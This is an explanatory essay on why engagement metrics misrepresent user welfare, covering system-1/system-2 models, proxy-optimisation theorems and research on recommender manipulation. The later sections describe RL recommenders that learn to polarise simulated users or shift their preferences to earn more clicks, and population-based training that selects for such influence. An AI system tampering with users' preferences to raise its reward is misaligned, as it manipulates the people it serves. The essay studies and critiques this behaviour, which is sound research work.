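The person opens a feed and consumes items one after another. Four quantities describe what happens:

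- *Value, v:* what an item is worth to system 2 on average, while system 2 is still interested.
- *Outside option, W:* what the person gives up by spending the time on an item instead of on something else.
- *Span, q:* the chance, after each item, that system 2 wants to go on.
- *Moreishness, p:* the chance that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the person moves to the next item without considering whether to leave.

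A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. The person consumes the first item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which makes the expected number of items

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

The person gains v and gives up W with each of these items, so the first phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average. System 1 makes no difference yet, because the person wants to continue anyway.

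The second phase starts when system 2 has had enough. If the last item didn't appeal to system 1, the person leaves at once. If it did, which has probability p, they consume another item, and they may get stuck again after that one. The expected number of extra items is

p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p)

These items bring system 2 nothing and still cost W each. Adding the two phases gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

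expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking its own weakness into account. If the expected utility of a visit is negative, the person stays away, so both utility and session length are zero.

When p is zero, the second term disappears from both formulas. If the value of items is held fixed, sessions can then be longer only because q is higher, so longer sessions do mean happier users and YouTube's inference is correct. The inference can fail when p is above zero, because a higher p makes a session longer but less valuable.

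### How engagement can rise as utility falls

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the first phase lasts five items on average and is worth 5. Now suppose the company makes its content more moreish but otherwise no better or worse.

| Moreishness, p | Items per visit | Utility of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 (the person stays away) |

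For each additional item, the user gives up exactly one unit of value that they could have gained by doing something else. A product team that raised p gradually would see one experiment after another succeed as the average visit doubled from five items to ten, but after the next small increase, the user would stop visiting.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. Sessions lengthen as moreishness (p) rises, as long as the user keeps coming, so engagement peaks at the point where coming stops being worthwhile. The researchers think this may explain why people who announce they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users, though they give no figures on how often this happens.

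It would be wrong to conclude that a good feed has no moreishness. A funnier video may be both harder to turn off and more enjoyable on reflection. To represent this, let value rise with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The utility of a visit becomes

5 + 4p − p/(1 − p)

Utility is highest at p = 0.5, where 4 = 1/(1 − p)² and a further increase in p adds as much through better items as it takes away through overuse. The visit is then worth 6 and lasts six items. Up to that point, engagement and utility rise together, so a company that pursues engagement also benefits its users. Beyond it, engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.90, when the average visit lasts 13.6 items and is worth nothing. A cautious company that removed all moreishness would therefore leave the user with five of the six units of utility, while one that maximised engagement would leave the user with none.

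Engagement can also mislead when people have no trouble with self-control. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Raghavan (2022) gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. If one clear video solves the problem, the person leaves. If the videos are confusing, the person has to watch several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is zero in both cases. If the clear video is worth 6 and q is zero, the visit lasts one item and has a utility of 5. If each confusing video is worth 1.5 and q is 0.8, engagement rises fivefold to five items, but utility halves to 2.5.

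Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value.

The same mathematics shows when engagement is a reasonable target. Suppose p never exceeds some small number α, and the average value of the available content always lies within β of a typical value v₀. Then a company that maximises engagement costs the user at most

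2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the length of the visit that would be best for the user. With α = 0.1, β = 0.05, v₀ = 2 and T = 5, the loss is at most about 0.7, on a visit worth roughly 5. If p can go as high as 0.5, the bound grows to about 2.6. Engagement therefore works well for a service whose items are all about equally good and easy to put down. That might describe a library of recipes, and it seems unlikely to describe a feed of short videos, but Kleinberg and colleagues did not measure p, q or v on any platform. Audits that compare engagement with what people say they want approach the gap more directly.

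### What a company can learn from its log

A company observes what users do, not p, q or v. Suppose that, after a change to the ranking, the average visit grows from five items to six. If the new content holds system 2's interest for longer, with q up from 0.8 to 0.83, the user's utility has risen from 5 to 6. If p has instead gone from zero to 0.5, utility has fallen from 5 to 4. In both cases, the company measures the same 20% increase in session length.

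In this model, a company can't always determine utility from session lengths, even if it knows their whole distribution and not just the average. The length of a session, plus one, is the sum of two independent waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p, so swapping the values of p and q leaves the distribution unchanged. When v = 4 and W = 1, content with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gives a utility of 14, while content with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 gives a utility of 2. A company could not tell which of the two it was serving from any amount of session-length data.

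A platform that infers what users value from what they do can serve them badly even if it isn't greedy. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately assume a platform that aims only to make its users happy but judges their happiness by their behaviour, and it still goes wrong. A charity that wrote a browser extension to re-rank people's feeds for their own good would have the same problem if it knew only what they clicked. So when a feed wastes people's evenings, that alone isn't evidence that its owner meant it to, because an owner with good intentions and the same data could have built the same feed.

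A model of a well-meaning platform doesn't show that real companies are innocent. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Companies can also know more about what users value than the platform in the model does, because they can see how many people come back, and system 2 (deliberate thinking) influences opening the app more than closing it.

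Designers can also experiment with the interface. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting reminders to take a break. A person who is still interested will go past the reminder, while one who stayed only because of system 1 gets a chance to leave. If many people leave right after a reminder, the content is probably moreish. Designers can also test this by turning autoplay on. If viewing of celebrity gossip then increases much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Both inferences assume that designers are right about how a reminder or autoplay affects people, which they can't confirm from the log.

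Showing more thumbnails gives system 2 a better choice, but each one is another chance to tempt system 1. If each thumbnail independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten will is about 65%. When Kleinberg and colleagues extended the model to menus, the menu that maximised engagement tended to have more options than the one that was best for the user. They also found an exception, in which a larger menu made system 2 more selective and led to shorter, better visits.

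### How much depends on the assumptions

The model treats items as independent draws from the same pool, so p and q stay the same throughout a session. In real viewing, what people have just watched can affect what they want next. Fleischman (2021) reports that *Down a Rabbit Hole*, a study by the marketing researchers Kaitlin Woolley and Marissa Sharif, found that people wanted more of a topic after one or two related videos, although the researchers had expected that they might tire of it. According to the American Marketing Association (2023), Woolley and Sharif's explanation is that watching similar things in a row brings the category to mind more readily, and people come to believe it is more enjoyable.

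If there is a rabbit-hole effect, the order of a feed matters, whereas in the model a feed that mixes cat videos and news behaves like the average of the two in any order. Ten cat videos in a row would hold people for longer than the same ten scattered through the feed, so a company could lengthen sessions just by reordering items. It is less clear whether this would be bad for users, since that depends on whether they enjoy the tenth video more or merely expect to.

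Kleinberg and colleagues checked one variation, in which system 2's interest fades steadily instead of ending at a random moment. The user then has a cut-off point, after which they would leave if given the chance, and behaves much as before.

A more serious weakness is that the user in the model estimates the worth of a visit correctly, which is why utility never falls below zero in the table. Suppose the user believes p is 0.8 when it is 0.9. They expect a visit to be worth 1, and it turns out to be worth −4. If they don't learn from the experience, they keep coming back and staying for 14 items, each visit leaves them worse off, and the company doesn't get the warning that a sudden departure would give.

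Some evidence suggests that people use social media more than they want to. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, covering Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. People who could set limits on their own future screen time used these services substantially less. Someone whose behaviour always matched their wishes would not need such a limit. Other results suggested that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how current use forms habits. The paper estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

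That estimate comes from fitting their own economic model to the experiment, so it is less direct than the finding about limits, but it gives a sense of scale. If 31% of the items in the first example were consumed against system 2's preferences, p would be about 0.69 and a visit would be worth about 2.75, roughly half of what it could be but well above zero. The two models define overuse differently, so the comparison shouldn't carry much weight. But it illustrates that people can overuse something considerably and still be better off with it than without it.

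The model of Kleinberg and colleagues also leaves out habits, a limitation they acknowledge. Its user is the same on every visit. If users form habits, a feed that is slightly too moreish this month could next month make them harder to satisfy elsewhere or quicker to open the app. Allcott and colleagues find that habits compound self-control problems over time, so leaving habits out probably makes engagement look like a better guide to what users value than it is.

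The model also treats system 2 as the real person. Ekstrand and Willemsen point out that when people say one thing and do another, they may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, or they may not understand what they really want. Someone who says they love documentaries but watches crime series every night may have a self-control problem, or may simply like crime series and be a little embarrassed about it. In the second case the recommender should ignore what they say about documentaries, but the model assumes this case doesn't occur.

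The model also gives no weight to system 1's pleasure. Once system 2 has lost interest, a cat video counts as worth nothing, even if the person watching is laughing. If each of these idle items is instead worth 0.5, the visit at p = 5/6 is worth 2.5 rather than zero, and a user who quits at that point is making a mistake. More idle items still make the visit worse as long as each is worth less than what the person would otherwise be doing. That reverses only if the extra videos are the best use of the person's time, which they might be for someone tired on a train.

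Finally, system 2 represents users' considered judgement, which can differ from what is actually good for them. If the nurse calmly decided that three documentaries were a good use of the night, her visit would score well in the model even though she would still be exhausted in the morning.

### What it takes for a user to steer

In the models discussed so far, users decide only when to come and when to leave. People who know that a recommender tracks what they do can also behave strategically, for instance by skipping a video they would enjoy because they don't want twenty more like it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes how much foresight this takes. The paper is purely theoretical, like the work it builds on.

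In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. For each recommendation, system 2 determines whether the person starts listening, and system 1 determines for how long. The service is designed to maximize listening time. Suppose a calm playlist is worth 10 to the user and holds them for ten minutes, while the singer is worth 8 and holds them for twenty. If the user accepts everything, the service will always recommend the singer. The calm playlist becomes the better choice for the service only if the user turns the singer down more than half the time.

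Often this costs the user nothing, because enough other people want the same thing and the service leads with calm music anyway. The difficult case is the one in which fans of the singer dominate. The user then has to give up something now to get better recommendations later. Let γ be the weight that the user puts on the next recommendation relative to the present one. Accepting the singer every time yields 8 at each step, for a total of 8/(1 − γ). Refusing once yields nothing now, and then 10 at each step, for a total of 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if 10γ is greater than 8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that the user takes into account. In general, with r(b) for the reward from the better item and r(a) for the reward from the tempting one, the user steers only if

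1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If the better item is worth 10 and the singer is worth 8, the user has to look more than five steps ahead. That threshold rises to ten steps if the singer is worth 9 and falls to two if the singer is worth 5. The user therefore has to look furthest ahead when the two items are close in value. With the singer worth 9, a refusal gives up 9 now for a gain of only 1 at each later step. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts the singer every time, and so looks like a fan in the service's records. In Shirali's terms, the algorithm has aligned the user with its own objective.

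A "not interested" button makes it easier for users to steer recommendations, but they still have to think ahead to find it worth using. Suppose the effort of clicking reduces the user's payoff by 1. The user can then enjoy the singer nearly half the time and still reveal what they want by clicking. The first step is now worth 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of zero, and the required horizon drops from 5 to 3.5. Even if clicking took almost no effort, the horizon would only fall to about 3.

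Real users probably face a heavier burden than this. Shirali assumes that people know what each kind of item is worth to them, and that the algorithm knows how people like them behave and responds in the way that best serves its own goal. The model also leaves out the people who make the content, who might respond with even more tempting items, and it assumes that system 2 decides what to start. But the tempting thumbnails that led YouTube to stop ranking by clicks suggest that people often start on impulse too. If so, even a far-sighted user will sometimes send the wrong signal.

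### Functional misalignment

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between what algorithms are optimised to do, which is to predict observable behaviour, and the human goals that the predictions are supposed to serve. It is "functional" because the system works as designed. The paper proposes three mechanisms, based on existing research rather than new data or experiments.

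Lerman's first argument is close to the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but adds a point about prediction. Lerman argues that impulsive (system 1) reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are faster, more frequent and more alike from person to person. A system trained on a log of behaviour will then be best at predicting what appeals to system 1, even if nobody designs it to favour such reactions. A recommender's engineers could check whether this holds for their system.

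The second mechanism is feedback. Recommender systems learn from what users do and then decide what users see next, which affects what they do. A company's log is therefore partly a record of its own earlier rankings. Lerman's clearest evidence is the MusicLab experiment, in which participants could see songs by unknown artists ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs took most of the downloads, but the most popular songs varied a lot between identical set-ups, and a song's quality, as measured in a control condition, was a poor predictor of its success. MusicLab used no personalisation or machine learning, so a popularity chart alone is enough to make behaviour a bad measure of quality.

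The third is what happens when such a system serves millions of people at once. Lerman attributes political hostility and some of the decline in young people's mental health to the amplification of anger and envy. Her argument is much less secure here, because researchers still dispute the causal effect of social media on mental health, as she acknowledges, and a mechanism that could produce a harm may account for only a small part of it.

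Lerman concludes that neither more behavioural data nor better predictions will close the gap. The example with p and q exchanged supports her for one kind of data, since the company would learn nothing new from a longer record of session lengths. But the mathematics does not support her broader claim that behaviour is a systematically biased proxy for what people want. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, behaviour is a good proxy when the content is about equally valuable and not very moreish. A modest amount of a different kind of data, such as departures after a break reminder, can help a company find out whether those conditions hold.

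She also argues that designers can't protect things like the diversity of what people see, or the stability of their preferences, by adding terms to a function that maximises engagement, because the feedback loop itself causes the harm. She proposes limits on optimisation instead. She may be right about some of these harms, but she gives no proof, and in field experiments she cites, changes to ranking modestly reduced polarisation without a substantial loss of engagement.

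## What optimisation does to anything the function leaves out

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. The party guest who can't stop eating chips shows how this can happen to engagement, but that case depends on a person acting against their own wishes. A recommender can also go wrong with users who always choose what they value. Its function may omit something they care about, or the recommender may favour items whose scores are mistakenly high. If it plans ahead, it can also raise its score by changing what people want.

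### Attributes missing from the function

Suppose a feed contains only entertainment and news, in shares a and b, so that a + b = 1. The user's utility is √a + √b, so the user benefits from more of either, but each addition is worth less than the one before. The designers' proxy counts only a.

| a | b | Proxy | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
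| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The designers improve the feed up to the halfway point. Those gains are gone by a = 0.8, and beyond that the user is worse off than at the start. The proxy rises steadily throughout, so a team that watched only the proxy would not know it had passed the best point.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and utility U rises with each of them. A constraint such as limited attention prevents a system from raising all of them without end. The designer writes a proxy that counts only J of the L attributes, and the system improves that proxy for as long as it can. Each attribute has a floor it can't fall below.

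If the system ever settles in one state, every attribute the utility function omits must be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above that value, the system could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on one the function includes, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled.

Reaching the floor need not be a disaster. In the table, the floor for news is zero, and a user with no news still has a utility of 1.00. The main theorem gives the conditions for something worse. Take any level of utility u, however low. Optimising a fixed proxy will eventually push utility down to u or below if

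- for every level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good is compact, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad; and
- at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, are enough for compactness. Suppose a + b = 1. If utility were also a + b, with no diminishing returns, it would be 1 for every mixture and the incomplete proxy would do no harm. How low an attribute can go matters just as much. If utility is −e^(−a) − e^(−b) and b can fall below zero, as well-being might, an even split gives −1.2, a = 3 and b = −2 give −7.4, and a = 5 and b = −4 give −54.6. Utility keeps falling as b falls, until b reaches a floor, if it has one.

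Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy because well-being is extremely hard to measure. To add illustrative numbers, suppose the feed starts with 1 for each counted attribute and 7 for each of the others, a total of 16. If the counted attributes rise equally and the others fall equally, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. If the attributes can't go below zero, the total ends at 14.1, with the two counted attributes at about 7.07 each. In the paper's calculations, every choice of two attributes for the proxy eventually led to a loss of utility.

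This theorem assumes that nobody changes the proxy, and it doesn't predict how soon the losses begin. It is also about the interests of whoever the proxy is supposed to represent. If that is the company, advertising revenue is a goal in itself, and a complete account of the company's goals could still omit things its users value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, as one remedy, preventing the system from changing any omitted attribute. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. But the system can then use only spare resources, and in the table there are none. The feed is already full, so holding b at 0.8 also holds a at 0.2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that protecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes is hard. Platforms' guardrails provide a small part of this protection, for what a company already measures.

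Their other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. When a = 0.2, utility rises at a rate of 1.12 with more entertainment and 0.56 with more news, so the system should increase entertainment. At a = 0.5 both rates are 0.71, and the designers should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the attributes that currently add most to utility when increased will improve utility over a small enough step. This assumes that the system lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so helps it raise a counted one. Without that assumption, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the system off immediately. The designers can combine the two remedies by letting the system trade only the most valuable attribute against the least valuable at each step, with the rest held fixed. The system then reaches the best possible state.

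Companies revise their proxies, but unlike the designer in the proof, they don't always know which attributes matter most. Facebook took about three years to cut the weight of an angry reaction from five times that of a like to zero. A team that can't measure well-being can't tell when improving it matters most.

A function that omits nothing can still fail if it rewards a means to the goal as well as the goal itself. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a large reward M for the real goal, but a very long period without reward follows. If the proxy also gives M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate stage, the system gets the most reward by staying there. A job site could have the same problem if it counted 100 points when a user finds a job and 5 points for each day a user spends browsing. If a user who finds a job then stays away for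 1,000 days, success yields about 0.1 points a day, compared with 5 for keeping the user looking. The function therefore favours endless browsing, even though finding a job is worth twenty times as many points as a day's browsing.

### Selecting items whose scores are too high

Now suppose the proxy omits nothing and is right on average, but contains random error. Measure both the score and the true value of each item in standard deviations from the mean. If the two are jointly normal (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation r, then for an item whose score is z

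expected value = r × z

If items' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with their value to the user, an item that scores 3 standard deviations above the mean has an expected value only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. This shortfall arises even though the scores aren't biased over the whole pool, because a recommender picks the items with the highest scores, and items score highly partly by being good and partly through errors in their favour.

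Selecting from more items widens the gap between score and value. The best score among 1,000 independent items averages about 3.2, which corresponds to an expected value of 1.6 when r is 0.5. Among a million items, the best score averages about 4.9 and its expected value is about 2.4, so the gap grows from 1.6 to 2.4. If r is 0.2, the correlation one platform found between its survey predictions and users' answers, the best of 1,000 items has an expected value of only about 0.65. Expected value still rises with the score, so in this case a company that searches more items gets less than it expects but doesn't make its users worse off.

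That reassuring result depends on how the errors are distributed. Some distributions have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose an item's score is its true value plus an error, and true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares normal errors, also with a standard deviation of 1, with heavy-tailed errors of a similar typical size (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom).

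| Score | Expected value, normal errors | Expected value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, an item can score 20, which would practically never happen with normal errors. Such a score nearly always comes from an extreme error, because extreme errors are far more common than extreme true values. An item that scores 3 is then a better choice than one that scores 20. For watch time, such an error could come from an eight-hour recording that someone leaves playing overnight.

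Only evidence about a given recommender can show which column describes it. A high correlation over the whole pool isn't enough, because most of the pool is ordinary items. A company could find out by asking users about its highest-scoring items separately. If those are no better than the items a little further down, the company should cap the score.

### Creators and users who respond to the score

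A correlation between score and value describes the items that existed when someone measured it, but creators then learn what the score rewards and make different items. Suppose a video maker has ten hours to spend on a video. Each hour of research adds one point to both its value and its score, while each hour on the title and thumbnail adds two points to the score and nothing to the value. Spending all ten hours on research gives a score and a value of 10, while spending them on the title and thumbnail gives a score of 20 and a value of zero. If creators earn more by ranking higher, they will move their hours to titles and thumbnails, and the score will become a poor guide to value even though the ranking program hasn't changed. BuzzFeed's staff and the Polish party whose posts turned negative described this kind of pressure after Facebook's 2018 change.

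In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz of Google Research criticise recommenders for ignoring how creators respond to them. They say most practical recommenders choose the best item for each user separately, without considering how the choice affects anyone else. But creators are independent actors with their own skills, costs and beliefs, and what users can watch next year depends on what creators decide to make.

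The textbook definition of recommendation, which picks the highest-scoring item for each user, ignores how those choices together affect which items remain available. Suppose a folk-music channel needs 1,000 listeners to survive. It is the favourite of 900 people, who would each get a utility of 1 from it and 0.5 from a pop channel. Another 200 people would each get 1 from the pop channel and 0.9 from folk. A recommender that gives everyone their favourite produces a total utility of 1,100 until the folk channel closes for lack of listeners, and 650 afterwards. If the recommender instead sends 100 of the pop fans to folk, the channel survives and the total stays at 1,090. To find this solution, the recommender has to account for the channel's total audience as well as score each pair of user and item correctly.

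Boutilier and colleagues want designers to use mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who pursue their own interests. They present a research agenda with a simplified model, so they don't establish how much value platforms now lose by ignoring creators.

Users also respond to the score, sometimes on behalf of other people. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with or avoided content to influence what others saw. Some users join campaigns to boost creators they believe the algorithm suppresses. In the paper's model, a recommender that can learn only the strongest patterns in its data gives a minority the majority's favourites. If enough people in the majority deliberately engage with an item the minority likes, the recommender learns the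 minority's taste and everyone's recommendations are at least as good as before. If they do this too much, the recommender misclassifies them as members of the minority.

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a site where people list the books they read. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then trained it again on data in which 80% of the readers of popular books had added niche titles. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved considerably, and overall accuracy barely changed. The readers who added titles were simulated activists, so the test doesn't show how real campaigns turn out. But it is a case where distorting a measure makes it more useful. Creators who game the score want to be seen, which may have nothing to do with viewers' interests, whereas these campaigners were trying to correct an error they had noticed.

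### Raising the score by changing the user

So far, users' tastes have stayed the same. If recommendations can alter tastes, a system has another way to raise its score. Suppose it makes five recommendations to one person. An item that suits the person's present tastes earns 0.3 clicks on average each time, for a total of 1.5. Another item earns only 0.2 clicks now, but it shifts the person's tastes so that each of the four later recommendations earns 0.6. The total is then

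0.2 + 4 × 0.6 = 2.6

A system that maximises total clicks over the five steps chooses the shift. Even a two-step horizon is enough, since 0.2 + 0.6 is more than 0.3 + 0.3. Only a myopic system, which maximises the response to the current recommendation alone, serves the tastes the person already has. At every step, the user in this example clicks on whatever they like at the time.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines this behaviour. Its causal diagram has arrows from recommendations to clicks and from clicks to reward, which is how the designers intend the system to earn its reward. Another path runs from a recommendation to the user's later interests, and from there to later clicks and reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can gain by influencing those interests. The system "exploits" tampering if its recommendations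 differ from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on interests. The five-step example meets the test for exploitation, because without the effect on tastes the second item would earn 0.2 every time and the system would never choose it.

They then ran a simulation that gave each user 30 political recommendations from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing posts. Each time users saw a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side rose, up to a maximum of 75%. The recommender used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each choice.

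The recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to find out which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half, when the user's views had become more extreme, it showed posts from the user's own side. Centrist users, whom it couldn't polarise, got centrist posts. It used the same strategy on types of user that were absent from training.

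Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third and then sticks with whichever source has done best, and it earned similar rewards. This is less surprising given that, by rough arithmetic, showing the strong left user only left-wing posts would earn 12 clicks without any polarisation, while the three-stage strategy could earn roughly 14. That advantage of about two clicks was still enough for training to arrive repeatedly at the polarising strategy, which changed the user greatly.

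Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulated users, based on research that found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The simulation therefore shows that an ordinary algorithm will find and use such an effect if one exists. It doesn't show how strong the effect is in real people, and Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their environment is far simpler than a commercial one.

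### Why a short horizon may not help

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that the incentive to influence later clicks can come back even when a recommender is made myopic, meaning that it gets no credit for those clicks. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the data it will later receive. A recommender can become more accurate this way by changing people's interests or by driving away the people who are hard to predict.

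Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when it exists but the system doesn't learn to act on it. They test for this with a simple game in which one action loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. A learner that maximises only its present reward should avoid that action, and ordinary learners nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, many learners took the action. Those that had taken it earlier were receiving the delayed point when the learners were compared, so selection favoured them, even though each learner still maximised only its present reward.

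They found the same tendency in a toy news recommender. In this simulation, people grow more interested in topics they see, and groups of users visit more often when they like the top story. Adding population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps it typically consisted of a single type of person.

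Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation, which was built so that interests and audiences shifted with or without population-based training.

Something similar to these experiments could plausibly happen in ordinary product development. A company might train only myopic rankers, test ten of them for three months, and keep the one whose users are most active at the end. If one ranker has made its users easier to please, the company will tend to select it, even if nobody intends this and no ranker plans ahead. Long experiments, which helped YouTube and Facebook recognise the value of quality, would carry more of this risk than short ones. How often real tests select for changed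 tastes is unknown.

### Estimating and penalising the change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers predict a new recommender's effect on people's preferences before releasing it. The method trains a model on records of what people saw and chose. The model infers each person's preferences and how they change, and can then simulate the same people using a different recommender.

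Designers also need a baseline for the predicted preferences, because people's tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues use both the person's initial preferences and those the person would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. They score each item a person chooses by its value under the new, initial, and natural preferences. A recommender that has greatly changed someone's preferences will score well on the new ones and badly on the other two.

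The table gives the results for simulated users. The penalised system is a long-horizon system that maximises the sum of all three scores.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user ends up with | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural shift | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system clearly got the most engagement, but its recommendations were worth nothing by the standards users had at the beginning. The myopic system also changed people, though less. The penalised system got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one, but users would have valued its recommendations far more by their original standards.

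Carroll and colleagues calculated those figures using the simulated users' true preferences, which no company has. When they evaluated the unpenalised long-horizon system with the learned model instead, its score by initial preferences was 1.28 rather than −0.08. The learned model thus overestimated the score of the system that had changed users most, although the penalised system still scored well above it. Carroll and colleagues also designed the environment to reward manipulation, and they caution that real tastes may change in more complicated ways. For instance, someone may come to like different articles because their beliefs about the world have changed.

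### Which preferences should count

Penalising a recommender for changing people requires a standard for judging the changes, because many are welcome, such as when someone discovers jazz through a recommendation. A system that kept everybody's tastes fixed would be a poor one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whether a change should be judged by the person before it, the person after it, or some combination of the two.

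In one example, Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. He rates the first such recommendation at −100 and, once converted, each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of these ratings will convert him whenever it has more than two steps. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time roughly follow this rule, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

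Using Bob's initial preferences throughout would protect him here. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and prevent him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count and find that each either permits influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that in many settings it would have the system do nothing.

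More data about Bob wouldn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem good if the numbers stay the same but the conspiracy theories are replaced with exercise, which Bob hates at first and later loves. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the formal description alone can't determine which change is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

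A more modest approach is to limit how much a recommender influences people without judging the direction of that influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing a person's expected preferences under a recommender with those under a baseline, and limiting the change both in any single step and in total over a period. Slower change gives people time to notice that their tastes are shifting and object. However, designers still have to choose the baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the right one depends on a person's culture and stage of life. The limits would also slow Bob's conversion to exercise.

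### What a field experiment found

These results don't show whether any working recommender changes people's tastes to make them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily optimise over a long enough horizon for the argument to apply. OneRec's reward model, for example, predicts how users will respond to a set of recommendations rather than what they will like next month.

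Real users may also resist a recommender's influence more than simulated users do. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who consume less when recommendations pull their opinions away from where they started, and assumes that opinions drift back once exposure falls. This model is also theoretical, though the paper cites surveys in which users report managing their consumption strategically. If many people behave like this, simulations with passive users exaggerate how much recommendations change opinions.

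*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the closest evidence from a real platform. A large short-video platform wanted people to watch less at night. It randomly chose a group of users and, between 1 and 5 a.m., raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. During the campaign week, this group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform stopped boosting the videos.

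Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to demand that already existed. In their account, some users would have liked more celebrity videos, but the recommender underestimated their interest and seldom showed them any, so it had little data to correct the estimate. It updated the estimate only after the campaign forced it to show these users the videos and they watched. It then went on recommending related videos.

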